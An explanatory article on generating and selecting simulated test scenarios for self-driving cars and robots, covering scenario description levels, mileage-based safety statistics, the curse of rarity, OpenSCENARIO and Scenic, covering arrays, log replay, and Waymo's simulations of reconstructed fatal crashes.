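# Generating and selecting simulated test scenarios for robots and self-driving vehicles in open-world settings

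## What a scenario test is and why real-world mileage is not enough

Scenario-based testing puts a self-driving car, drone or robot through situations that testers have chosen beforehand, mostly in simulation, to see how it behaves. Each situation usually lasts a few seconds, such as another car cutting in ahead or a person reaching across the worktop while a robot arm is moving. Developers run large numbers of these tests before releasing a new version of their software. A simulated crash hurts nobody, and testers can repeat it after changing the software.

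Self-driving cars, drones and household robots are embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body. They work in an open world, where nobody can list in advance everything that exists or might happen. Unlike a chess program, which only encounters legal chess positions, a delivery robot may encounter a mattress on the pavement or a dog that wants to play with it. Testers can only run a finite number of tests, so they have to choose which situations to include.

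### The test loop

The system under test is the driving system or robot policy (the program that turns what a robot senses into movements) whose behaviour the tester is testing. A scene is a snapshot of the environment and everything in it at one moment. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, including what the other actors do. These definitions come from Ulbrich and colleagues. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) gives their fuller version, in which a scenario has at least two scenes and includes the actors' goals as well as their actions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds, weather and times of day, in which the developer intends the system to operate. If a robotaxi's domain excludes snow, a scenario on packed snow lies outside it.

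In a simulated motorway test where a car cuts in from the next lane, the tester gives the simulator a scenario file with the road, the starting positions and the other car's manoeuvre. The simulator works out what the sensors of the driving system being tested would register. It sends the system this information either as raw camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) or as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The system returns steering and braking commands, the simulator moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second, and the exchange repeats until the manoeuvre is over or the cars have collided. A scoring program then checks the run against a failure criterion, such as any contact between the two cars. The tester stores the result with the scenario's settings, the software version and a recording of the run, so that engineers can replay a failure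 and test later versions in the same situation.

This is closed-loop simulation, because the system's actions change what happens next. If the car brakes early, for example, the gap stays wide for the rest of the run to build on. Playing a recorded drive to the system and comparing its commands with the human driver's takes fewer resources, but the system's mistakes then don't affect what happens later in the drive. A scenario does not include the rule for judging the result, and *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows an international standard in using the term "test case" only for the two together.

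### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Engineers need scenarios described in words so that they can discuss hazards, but a simulator needs numbers. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) therefore proposes three levels of description, each refining the one above. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario expresses that description as parameters with ranges or distributions. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a fixed value, so it is ready to run. The table applies the levels to the cut-in and to a household robot, with illustrative numbers.

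| Level | Cut-in | Fetching a mug |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A car in the next lane cuts in ahead of the system under test on a motorway | A robot fetches a mug from a cluttered counter with a person nearby |
| Logical | Gap 5 to 60 m; other car slower by 0 to 10 m/s; lane change takes 2 to 6 s | Mug 10 to 50 cm from the edge; 3 to 15 other objects; person 0.3 to 2 m away, reaching across after 0 to 5 s |
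| Concrete | Gap 20 m; other car slower by 5 m/s; lane change takes 3 s | Mug 30 cm from the edge; 8 objects in set positions; person 0.6 m away, reaching across after 2 s |

One functional scenario can include both a harmless cut-in and a near-certain crash. If the other car keeps its speed, the car behind has to slow to the same speed before the gap closes, which takes a steady deceleration of v²/(2d) for a speed difference v and a gap d. The concrete cut-in in the table needs about 0.6 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. With a 10-metre gap and a speed difference of 10 m/s, the car needs 5 m/s², which is hard braking. If the system also takes half a second to react, only 5 metres remain and the car needs 10 m/s², roughly the limit of tyres on dry asphalt.

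*1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) points out that the number of concrete scenarios a logical scenario yields depends on the number of variables, the width of their ranges and the step size. Steps of 1 metre, 1 m/s and half a second give 5,544 versions of the cut-in, and halving every step gives 39,627. The count is partly the tester's choice, because nothing in the traffic determines the step size. A logical scenario that uses distributions instead of ranges also shows exposure, which is how often a situation occurs in real operation. A cut-in with a 5-metre gap and a speed difference of 10 m/s may fall within the same ranges as a gentle merge but be thousands of times less common.

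The term "concrete scenario" causes some confusion. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates scenarios that fix parameter values from scenarios that fix whole trajectories, meaning where everything is at each moment. A concrete scenario leaves the tested car's behaviour unspecified, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes, so the full trajectories and outcome of a closed-loop test are unknown until someone runs it.

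### How many miles would prove a car safe

An alternative to scenario testing is to drive the car in real traffic and count what goes wrong. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving that would take. Their benchmark was the 2013 US death rate with human drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

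Begin with the kindest case, a car that never fails during the test. Let R be the failure rate per mile that the developer wants to rule out. If the true rate were R, the chance of driving n miles without a failure would be (1 − R)ⁿ, which for small R is very nearly e^(−Rn). Once that chance has fallen to 1 − C, the developer can claim with confidence C that the true rate is below R. Solving for the distance gives

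n = −ln(1 − C) / R.

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, and dividing it by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

A developer may also want to estimate the failure rate itself, not just show that it is below some ceiling. The relative error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of failures observed, so estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures. Observing 96 deaths at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The table compares deaths with more common outcomes, using Kalra and Paddock's human rates and formulas.

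| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a lower rate | Miles to estimate that rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A lower death rate takes more miles to demonstrate. To show that a car's death rate is one-tenth that of human drivers, a developer needs 2.75 billion miles without a death. The same formula applies to robots, with attempts in place of miles. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures a bystander in fewer than one in 100,000 attempts to fetch a mug, a developer needs about 300,000 attempts without an injury.

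### What the robotaxi fleets have now driven

When Kalra and Paddock made their calculations, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since driven more than two hundred times as far. Waymo reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles in February 2026, and its safety data page, which includes only miles with no human driver, showed 271.3 million at the end of June. The total had passed 300 million by late October, as Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*. The fleet added about 50 million miles between March and June, and at that pace it would take about sixteen months to drive 275 million.

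Mileage on this scale is enough to settle some questions. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, about 3 instead of an expected 58. Ordinary crashes can be compared over far less driving. An independent study covered by TechSpot in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

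It is harder to draw conclusions about deaths from Waymo's mileage, even though the total has passed 275 million. At the human rate in the RAND calculation, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, so any conclusion depends on a handful of events. The calculation also assumes no deaths, while the "serious injury or worse" category on Waymo's page counts deaths and serious injuries together. The 1.09 rate is also the wrong benchmark because it averages over all American roads, and Waymo itself advises against national benchmarks because crash rates vary so much from place to place. Waymo's own comparison excludes freeways and comes from cities with hardly any snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' point that the cars stay on urban roads that have been mapped beforehand. Three hundred million such miles are weak evidence about how safely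 the cars would drive in a blizzard or on a country lane.

Other fleets have driven far fewer miles. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. Even if all those miles were driverless and free of deaths, they would rule out, at 95% confidence, only death rates above 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the rate for human drivers.

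Kalra and Paddock said that developers could not drive such distances before releasing their cars, and the growth of the fleets has not proved them wrong about this. Waymo drove its miles by carrying the public. It describes the results as retrospective and uses other methods to decide whether a release is ready.

### Why each software change weakens the evidence

The formula treats all n miles as trials of one unchanging system, but fleets change their software repeatedly. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, as saying that the car on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of the recorded miles. An update that makes the car brake earlier for cut-ins might also make it brake for plastic bags, which could cause a collision if a lorry is close behind.

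If only miles driven on the current software count, each update sets n back to zero. Suppose a fleet covers 17 million miles a month, about Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, and receives new software monthly. Each version then drives 17 million miles before it is replaced, and even a record with no deaths shows only that its death rate is below about 18 per 100 million miles, some 16 times the human rate. Discarding all the old miles is too strict, since successive versions share most of their code and engineers know what they changed. But counting any of them toward the new version requires an argument that the change did no harm, and that argument can't come from the old miles. Testers can, however, run the new version through every stored scenario before release and compare the results with the old version's.

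A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list, objects to how Kalra and Paddock frame the problem. Every developer takes precautions when building a car, and so has some grounds for confidence before it drives. The contributor thinks it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to those grounds than to judge a car solely by its accident-free miles. This seems the better way to reason, and scenario tests are an obvious source of confidence before a car drives in public. The contributor still finds the assumption that nothing changes useful, because a safety claim that fails even under that generous condition is plainly too optimistic.

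Averages over miles also hide specific weaknesses. Sataua reports that on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective changes. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a crash rate would not include them. A logical scenario for a lane closure, with cone spacing and the position of the first sign as parameters, tests for this weakness directly.

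### The curse of rarity

The mileage problem is part of a more general one, which Liu and Feng (2022) named and analysed in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Dangerous events are so rare that most recorded data contain almost no information about them, and the amount of data a developer needs grows steeply as the events get rarer. An engineer can learn a lot about lane-keeping from thousands of hours of uneventful motorway driving, but almost nothing about cut-ins that end in a crash.

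Liu and Feng distinguish this from the older "curse of dimensionality", which comes from the number of variables. With 20 values for each variable, three variables make 8,000 combinations and ten make about 10 trillion, so testing every combination is practical for a cut-in but not for a busy junction. Rarity is a problem even with three variables. Suppose one real cut-in in a million ends in a crash. A tester who draws gaps, speeds and lane-change times as often as they occur in traffic will need a million runs, on average, to see the first crash, and about 96 million to estimate the crash rate to within 20%.

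The same arithmetic makes learning harder. Developers train a neural network by averaging over many samples to estimate how to adjust it. Liu and Feng divide the samples into critical and normal ones, and assume that the normal ones add noise to this estimate but on average no information. Under that assumption, leaving out the normal samples keeps the estimate correct on average. If critical samples also typically have no larger an effect than other samples, the variance falls to at most its original value multiplied by the share of critical samples. If one sample in a million is critical, a developer who averages over all of them needs at least a million times as much data for the same precision.

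Someone still has to identify the critical samples. Liu and Feng argue that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses that the car handled well. Much of a crash recording may also be uninformative, up to the moment another driver does something dangerous.

The two curses, rarity and high dimensionality, each limit the methods used against the other. Importance sampling addresses rarity by drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and reweighting the results, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. When Liu and Feng wrote, most tests built on it could handle only short stretches of driving with few other road users. Deep learning handles many variables well but learns poorly from a signal that appears once in a million samples.

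Simulating more miles does not by itself solve this problem. A simulator that only reproduced everyday traffic, with deaths at the human rate, would produce one death in about 92 million miles, and the tester would have to simulate all of those miles. In its February 2026 announcement, Waymo cited billions of simulated miles alongside the 200 million real ones, and its examples are events that engineers can request directly, including a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

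## Describing scenarios as parameters, rules and programs

A simulator can produce thousands of versions of a cut-in only if a tester has specified what can change, within what limits and in which combinations. The logical scenario in the previous section had three parameters: the gap, the speed difference and the lane-change time. It left out the road, the weather and everything else on the motorway, any of which could make the tested car fail.

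### Six layers of a road scene

Researchers in PEGASUS, a German project on automated motorway driving, sorted the contents of a road scene into layers so that engineers would describe scenes in the same way. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended this layer model to city streets. The last column of the table applies it to the cut-in.

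| Layer | Contents | Parameters of the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Road layout and surface, markings, signs, traffic lights | Number of lanes, sharpness of the bend |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails, street lamps | Distance to the guardrail |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, cones, covered markings | Position of the first cone |
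| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, people, animals, loose objects | Gap, speed difference, lane-change time |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy road | Rainfall, height of the sun |
| 6. Digital information | State of traffic lights and switchable signs, radio messages | Speed limit shown on an overhead sign |

The three original parameters are all in layer 4, so the 5,544 versions of the cut-in counted earlier all take place on the same road in the same weather.

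Layers 1 to 3 stay fixed for the whole scenario, while layers 4 and above can change over time. A tree beside the road belongs to layer 2. It moves to layer 4 while it is falling and to layer 3 once it lies across the lane. A traffic light is in layer 1 as an object, but its changing colour is in layer 6.

Scholtes and colleagues leave out anything that depends on a particular road user, such as friction. Layer 5 includes a wet road, but grip also depends on the tyres, so the same cut-in is harder for a car with worn ones. They also leave out what each driver or sensor can see past a parked van, which a tester can calculate from the positions in the other layers.

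The layers also help testers decide how much to simulate. A planning program that receives a ready-made list of objects needs only the road and the moving actors, while a camera system also needs the buildings and the rain. Scholtes and colleagues expect perception tests to need more detail than the model includes, such as reflections, dirt and the materials of surrounding objects.

Layer 1 is hard to vary in practice. In *Exploring Flexible Scenario Generation in Godot Simulator*, Peralta and Qin (2024) point out that developers build the road maps for driving simulators such as the open-source CARLA by hand, so any guarantee from the tests holds only for those maps. Their alternative traces a road from an image, fits a curve to it and bends the curve within set limits to make new roads. They still tune the tracing by hand for each image, and tree shadows can distort the traced edge of the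 road.

### Scripting events in OpenSCENARIO

A list of parameters doesn't specify who does what, or when. ASAM (2026), an industry body that sets standards for vehicle simulation, publishes two formats for describing these actions and their timing. OpenSCENARIO XML is for precisely scripted events, and OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language) is for looser descriptions whose details a tool fills in.

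An XML scenario is a storyboard made up of stories, which are made up of acts. In ASAM's *Storyboard and entities*, the act determines when something happens and a "maneuver group" inside it determines who does it. Each event then pairs a trigger with an action. A tester could script the cut-in like this:

1. Name the road file, which is separate and usually in a format called OpenDRIVE.
2. Put the tested car in the middle lane at 30 m/s and the other car 60 metres ahead in the right-hand lane at 25 m/s.
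3. Start an act with the other car as its actor.
4. Set the trigger to a distance of 20 metres between the cars.
5. Set the action to a lane change that takes 3 seconds.
6. End the scenario after 20 seconds.

If the tested car keeps its speed, it closes the distance by 5 metres a second and the lane change begins after 8 seconds. But the test is closed-loop, and a cautious system might slow down when it detects the slower car in the next lane. The distance might then never fall to 20 metres, so there would be no cut-in. The tester could trigger the lane change by time instead, but then the distance at the cut-in would depend on how the tested car had driven until then.

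ASAM's *Introduction* to the standard lists what the format leaves out, including models of how drivers behave, detailed vehicle dynamics and any evaluation of the result. A file can specify rain, but the simulator's developers decide how it affects the sensors and tyres. ASAM therefore warns that the same file may give different results on different simulators.

Version 1.1, released in 2021, added support for logical scenarios. The tester writes a second file that lists how the parameters vary, and ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file* describes two ways to vary them. With stepped ranges, the tool runs every combination, so 56 gaps, 11 speed differences and 9 lane-change times make 5,544 runs. With random draws, the tester gives each parameter a distribution, such as a normal curve or a histogram, and sets the number of runs.

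The standard's random distributions treat parameters as independent, which is unrealistic for a cut-in. Few drivers would pull out 5 metres ahead of a car going 10 m/s faster, but with independent draws, a large speed difference is as likely when the gap is short as when it is long. To link the parameters, the tester can list complete sets of values, but must first work out which combinations are realistic.

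ASAM (2026) designed the DSL for larger test programmes. Testers can build complex scenarios out of simple ones and describe them without choosing a particular map. ASAM's tutorial uses a cut-out, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and exposes a stopped vehicle. The tester specifies that the leading car gets 20 to 200 metres ahead and that the cut-out takes 1 to 4 seconds, but leaves the starting speeds open. The tester also sets a goal of ten cut-outs to each side. If too few go to the right, the tester can add `keep(side == right)` to restrict further runs to that side.

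The DSL standard defines which runs count as valid examples of a description, but not how a tool should find them. One tool might produce a single valid run and another a representative sample. Two testers could therefore give the same file to different tools that meet the standard and test different situations.

Gamage and Gamage (2026) estimate in *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* that a scenario takes 20 to 50 lines in the DSL and 150 to 300 in XML. But fewer simulators can run scenarios written in the DSL, so they wrote a compiler that turns it into commands for CARLA. In their demonstration, a lorry overtakes a car, cuts in and brakes sharply. The scenario also specifies how the car reacts, so the run shows that the compiler works but does not test a driving system.

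### Writing the cut-in as a Scenic program

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, present a language in which a scenario is a probabilistic program, meaning a program that makes random choices and so can give a different result each time it runs. The tester writes the ranges and the rules, and Scenic finds scenes that satisfy them. The cut-in might look like this, in slightly simplified form:

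```
gap = Range(5, 60)          # metres, bumper to bumper
slower_by = Range(0, 10)    # metres per second
change_time = Range(2, 6)   # seconds

ego = new Car on road, with speed 30
spot = (front of ego) offset by (3.5, 0)   # one lane to the right
other = new Car ahead of spot by gap,
    with speed 30 - slower_by,
    with behavior ChangeLaneLeft(change_time)

require slower_by * slower_by / (2 * gap) > 3
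```

"Ego" is the usual name for the tested car, and `ChangeLaneLeft` is a lane-change routine that the tester writes separately. The last line uses the braking formula from the previous section to keep only cut-ins that need deceleration above 3 m/s².

Scenic begins by drawing a value for every random quantity, including the ego's starting position on the road. Suppose it draws a gap of 20 metres and a speed difference of 5 m/s. The required deceleration is only about 0.6 m/s², so Scenic discards the scene and draws again. A gap of 10 metres and a difference of 9 m/s require about 4 m/s², which satisfies the rule. By default, Scenic also requires objects to lie inside the permitted area, be visible from the ego and not overlap. If the scene meets these requirements too, Scenic sends it to the simulator.

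This method is called rejection sampling. About one draw in 23 satisfies the braking rule, and all of those draws have a gap of less than 17 metres, although the first line allows gaps of up to 60 metres. The share of these runs that end in a crash is therefore not the crash rate for cut-ins in general. The ranges also don't reflect how often each value occurs in real traffic, because `Range` makes every value equally likely.

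Strict rules can make sampling slow because many draws are rejected. Fremont and colleagues reduce the number of rejected draws by first removing impossible positions, such as those where a car's centre is so close to the edge of the road that its side would stick out. This could cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more. Every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds. Scenic's *Scene Generation* explains that the sampler would run forever if no scene could satisfy the rules, so Scenic stops after 2,000 draws by default. If one draw in a thousand is acceptable, it will still stop without finding a scene about 14% of the time.

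During the simulation, Scenic sets the other actors' actions at each time step and reads back every object's position. Another car can therefore respond to the ego vehicle, for example by braking whenever something comes within 5 metres.

A rule about the starting scene can't guarantee what happens later. With a gap of 10 metres and a speed difference of 9 m/s, an ego that doesn't brake draws level with the other car in just over a second, before the other car could finish even the quickest lane change. The tester then gets a sideways collision or a near miss instead of the intended cut-in. Scenic has a `require eventually` rule that discards any run in which a chosen event, such as the other car getting in front, never happens. Using it here would be a mistake because it would also discard runs in which the ego failed to brake and hit the other car's side.

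Testers can also start from a single known failure and vary it. Scenic's `mutate` command adds random noise to the positions and directions of chosen objects. Fremont and colleagues took one image that a car-detection network had misclassified and varied its features separately to find the cause. They then replaced part of the network's training data, which improved its results on the original test set. They also used Scenic with an aircraft navigation system from Boeing and with the Apollo driving system, which they tested in simulation and on a real track.

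### Covering combinations with fewer tests

Ten parameters with only five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At a minute per run, one simulator would need more than 18 years to try them all.

Many failures depend on only a few parameters, so testers can aim to cover every combination of a few at a time. A covering array of strength t is a list of tests in which, for any t parameters, every combination of their values appears at least once. These four tests cover every pair of values for three parameters with two values each, where a full set would need eight tests:

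| Test | Gap | Speed difference | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Large | Dry |
| 2 | Short | Small | Wet |
| 3 | Long | Large | Wet |
| 4 | Long | Small | Dry |

With five values per parameter, any two parameters have 25 combinations of values. Each test contains only one of these combinations, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests. Twenty-five tests are enough for at most six parameters, and ten parameters take a few dozen. If 25 tests could cover every pair of ten parameters, each combination would appear exactly once, so no two tests could have the same value for more than one parameter. But each test would share its value of each parameter with four other tests. Over ten parameters that makes 40 different tests, and there are only 24 others.

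The design uses a few dozen tests instead of nearly ten million. It also covers more value pairs than random selection, since 40 tests drawn at random would contain only about 80% of them on average. The minimum number of tests rises quickly with strength, to 125 for covering every combination of values of any three parameters and 625 for any four.

Covering arrays can miss failures that need more than t factors at once. The four tests in the table include every pair, but none combines a short gap, a large speed difference and a wet road, which is probably the most dangerous combination. With ten parameters, a pairwise set of 40 tests contains at most 40 of the 125 value combinations for any three of them.

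Cutting a continuous parameter into steps also leaves out the values between them. Five evenly spaced gaps between 5 and 60 metres are 5, 18.75, 32.5, 46.25 and 60. If the tested car loses track of the other car only at gaps between 8 and 12 metres, even testing all 9,765,625 combinations will miss the fault. The tester could instead divide the range into five bins of 11 metres and draw a random value from each. A test in the bin from 5 to 16 metres would then have a 36% chance of falling in the faulty range, so several tests in that bin would probably find the fault.

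The meaning of a coverage figure depends on its strength. Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, divided five parameters of a pedestrian or cyclist crossing into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins, which makes 15,120 combinations. They ran just over 1,000 scenarios and reported 100% coverage of the parameter space because every bin had appeared at least once. This is strength 1 coverage, which nine well-chosen tests could achieve. Covering every pair of bins from different parameters would take at least 72 tests. They also report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is more informative but depends on how they identified them.

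### Where the scenario types come from

Testers must choose a type of scenario, such as a cut-in, before they can vary its parameters, such as the gap between vehicles. Many scenario types come from hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how a system could cause harm and in what circumstances. Two international standards guide this work for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a brake controller that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera can't pick out a white lorry against a bright sky.

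An analyst might start with one of the car's functions, such as keeping a safe distance, and ask how it could go wrong. For example, the car could brake too late. The analyst then asks where late braking would hurt somebody, such as in a short-gap cut-in, and what might cause it, such as spray on the camera or a low trailer that the radar misses. The cut-in becomes a scenario type, the spray becomes a parameter in layer 5, and the trailer becomes a parameter in layer 4.

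Shekar and Arab used an analysis of this kind to define six types of scenario. Three involve other vehicles: a car ahead that stops suddenly, a vehicle that cuts in and an oncoming car that drifts across the centre line. The others are an adult crossing the road, a child running out from between parked vehicles and a cyclist crossing from the right. They treat the child as a separate type from the adult because the parked vehicles hide the child until the last moment, so the test also shows how quickly the car being tested detects a person.

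None of the six scenario types is a lane closure, so running them any number of times would not show whether the car would drive into a closed lane. The omission is reasonable because the types were meant to test emergency manoeuvres, but any list of types has the same limitation. Scenic, for example, can choose between scenario types at random. One of Fremont and colleagues' examples gives a driver running a red light a weight of 2, and a jaywalker and a parked car a weight of 1 each. When all three are possible, their probabilities are a half, a quarter and a quarter, which add up to 1. Any type not on the list, such as a loose cow, therefore has a probability of zero, however many scenes the tester draws.

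Random sampling can still produce unforeseen combinations of familiar elements. A program can generate a jaywalker stepping out just as a lorry cuts in on an icy bend, even if nobody thought of that scenario, as long as it contains all of those elements and allows them to occur together. ASAM says that the DSL can help testers find unknowns, which is plausible for unforeseen combinations but much less so for unforeseen objects and behaviour, because a tool can't put a cow on the road unless someone has added one to the program. An analyst can use the six layers as a checklist and ask what else might be present in each, but layer 4 includes "miscellaneous objects" without listing them. ISO 21448 treats unknown hazardous scenarios as a separate problem, and developers have to look for them outside their existing lists, for example in recordings of real traffic.

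## Building scenarios from driving logs, crash records and text

A fleet of cars records far more driving than anyone could watch, so developers use software to pick out short stretches and turn them into tests.

### From a recorded drive to a test

Suppose a car records an hour of motorway driving, during which another car cuts in ahead of it. Turning those few seconds into a test takes four steps:

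1. Detect the stretch. A program searches the log for any vehicle that crosses into the recording car's lane less than 60 metres ahead.
2. Extract the tracks. Perception software converts the sensor data into a position, heading and speed for every road user at each moment.
3. Fit the tracks to a logical scenario. Here the gap is 20 metres, the other car is slower by 5 m/s and the lane change takes 3 seconds.
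4. Put the system under test in the recording car's place, and either replay the other vehicles' movements or perturb them, meaning change them slightly.

A rule for detecting cut-ins finds only cut-ins, but scoring how dangerous each road user's behaviour was can also pick out stretches of driving that fit no scenario type on the tester's list. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases this score on measures such as the time to collision and how unusual a vehicle's path is. It compares the score with an estimate for the same vehicle if it had continued in its lane at a constant speed, and labels the real behaviour unsafe if it scores as more dangerous. The labels are relative, though, because Stoler and colleagues set the threshold so that "safe", "neutral" and "unsafe" behaviour would each make up about a third of the data.

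Fitting many recorded cut-ins to the same logical scenario also shows which parameter values occur together in real traffic. However, the fitting loses some detail. A cut-in where the driver starts to pull out, hesitates and then continues may have the same three parameter values as a smooth one.

### Why replayed traffic misleads

In log replay, the other actors repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the tested car does. This works well while the car stays close to the recorded path, but can give the wrong result when it behaves differently.

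Suppose the recording car in the example is travelling at 30 m/s, with a third car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. When the cut-in begins, the recording car's human driver waits a second and then slows to 25 m/s over four seconds. The driver behind does the same a second later, and the gap between the two cars shrinks from 20 metres to 15.

A tester now replays the log with a more cautious system. The tested car brakes at 3 m/s² as soon as the cut-in begins and slows to 21 m/s to leave more room ahead. The car behind still follows its recorded motion, holding 30 m/s for two seconds and then slowing gently. After four seconds it has closed the 20-metre gap and hits the tested car from behind at a relative speed of 6.5 m/s. Unless the simulator stops the run on contact, the car behind then drives through the tested car. A real driver who copied the tested car's braking one second late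 would have lost only 9 of the 20 metres.

The scoring program records a crash, although braking early was sensible. The system would have passed if it had braked as late as the human driver did. Developers who tuned their software to avoid such crashes would be training it to brake later.

Replay can also hide failures. If a recorded driver swerved around the recording car, the replayed vehicle will swerve even when the tested car pulls out in front of it too late for a driver to react. Making the other vehicles respond, with either a simple rule for keeping their distance or a traffic model learned from data, is a better remedy than ignoring every collision from behind. Ignoring those collisions would miss faults such as the tested car braking hard for a plastic bag.

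### Making ordinary recordings dangerous

Most recorded cut-ins are harmless, so testers often alter them to make them more dangerous. They can shorten the gap by hand or have software choose a new path for one of the vehicles. Some methods choose the path that brings that vehicle closest to the tested car. Stoler and colleagues argue that this makes other drivers unrealistically aggressive, so they designed RCG (Real-world Crash Grounding) to choose paths that resemble behaviour in real crashes.

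Stoler and colleagues began with about 1,000 surveillance videos of traffic accidents. After removing those with poor images, unavoidable collisions or too little footage before the crash, they had 144 crashes involving 385 road users. Software estimated each road user's path from the video, and people labelled how each one's actions had affected the danger. The researchers had already trained a neural network to group similar behaviour in everyday driving, and they used the labelled crashes to refine it.

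RCG perturbs a recording by changing one vehicle's path. A prediction model generates 32 candidate paths. RCG keeps the six that come closest to where the tested car drove in earlier runs, then selects the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour.

Stoler and colleagues added this selection step to two existing methods, CAT and SEAL, and trained driving agents on the resulting scenarios. The agents' average success rate rose from 36.8% to 40.4% with CAT and from 39.8% to 42.8% with SEAL. The new scenarios were easier, and agents completed about 39% of them, compared with 32% or 33% of the old ones.

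Easier scenarios can still be better tests if the old failures came from behaviour no real driver would show. The evidence for this is modest. Vehicles' accelerations became more like those in the original recordings, particularly with SEAL, but their turning hardly changed. The recordings also show ordinary driving, which is an odd standard for judging how realistic a crash is.

### Simulating real fatal crashes

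A developer can also start from official crash records. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) looked for every fatal crash from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, which overlaps Waymo's service area. They found 107 and obtained records for 92. They excluded vehicles unlike Waymo's, roads with speed limits above 45 mph and places where Waymo had no suitable map, which left 72 crashes.

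An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other evidence. Its staff did not know the work was for Waymo. Scanlon and colleagues then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations the software replaced the initiator, who had made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light. In the other 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react. They ran each simulation five times and reported the worst result.

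The researchers worked out where the two vehicles' paths would cross if neither driver reacted, and timed the Waymo car to reach that point together with the other vehicle. If they had started the Waymo car where the human driver had been, and the human had been speeding, the Waymo car would have kept to the limit, arrived later and might have missed the other vehicle altogether. They started the Waymo car far enough back that the other vehicle was outside its sensor range.

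The other vehicle followed a fixed path and never tried to avoid the crash. Scanlon and colleagues consider this a conservative assumption, because real drivers often brake or swerve at the last moment. The table shows their results.

| Type of crash | Initiator simulations (all avoided) | Responder simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
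| Pedestrian | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Front-to-rear | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score for initiators is limited evidence of driving skill. Many of these crashes began when a driver ran a red light or drifted out of the lane, and a car that follows the rules and stays in its lane avoids them almost by definition. Turning left across oncoming traffic is a better test because the car has to judge the gap.

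The responder simulations are harder, and Waymo's software avoided 82% of the 39 crashes. Four others became less severe. In these, a vehicle turned left across the Waymo car's path, and the Waymo car hit it at 13 to 35 mph, while the human drivers had been going 39 to 51 mph. The remaining three crashes were unchanged, and in each of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. The 82% is imprecise because the sample is small. If the 39 were a random sample of such crashes, the 95% confidence interval would be about 67% to 91%.

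### What police records leave out

Police reports rarely describe traffic that wasn't involved in the crash, so most of the simulated roads were emptier than the real ones. A van that had hidden a turning car from the human driver, for example, would be missing from the simulation. The timing of traffic lights was sometimes unknown too. Where a light might have changed from green to amber, Scanlon and colleagues varied the time of the change in half-second steps and reported the worst outcome.

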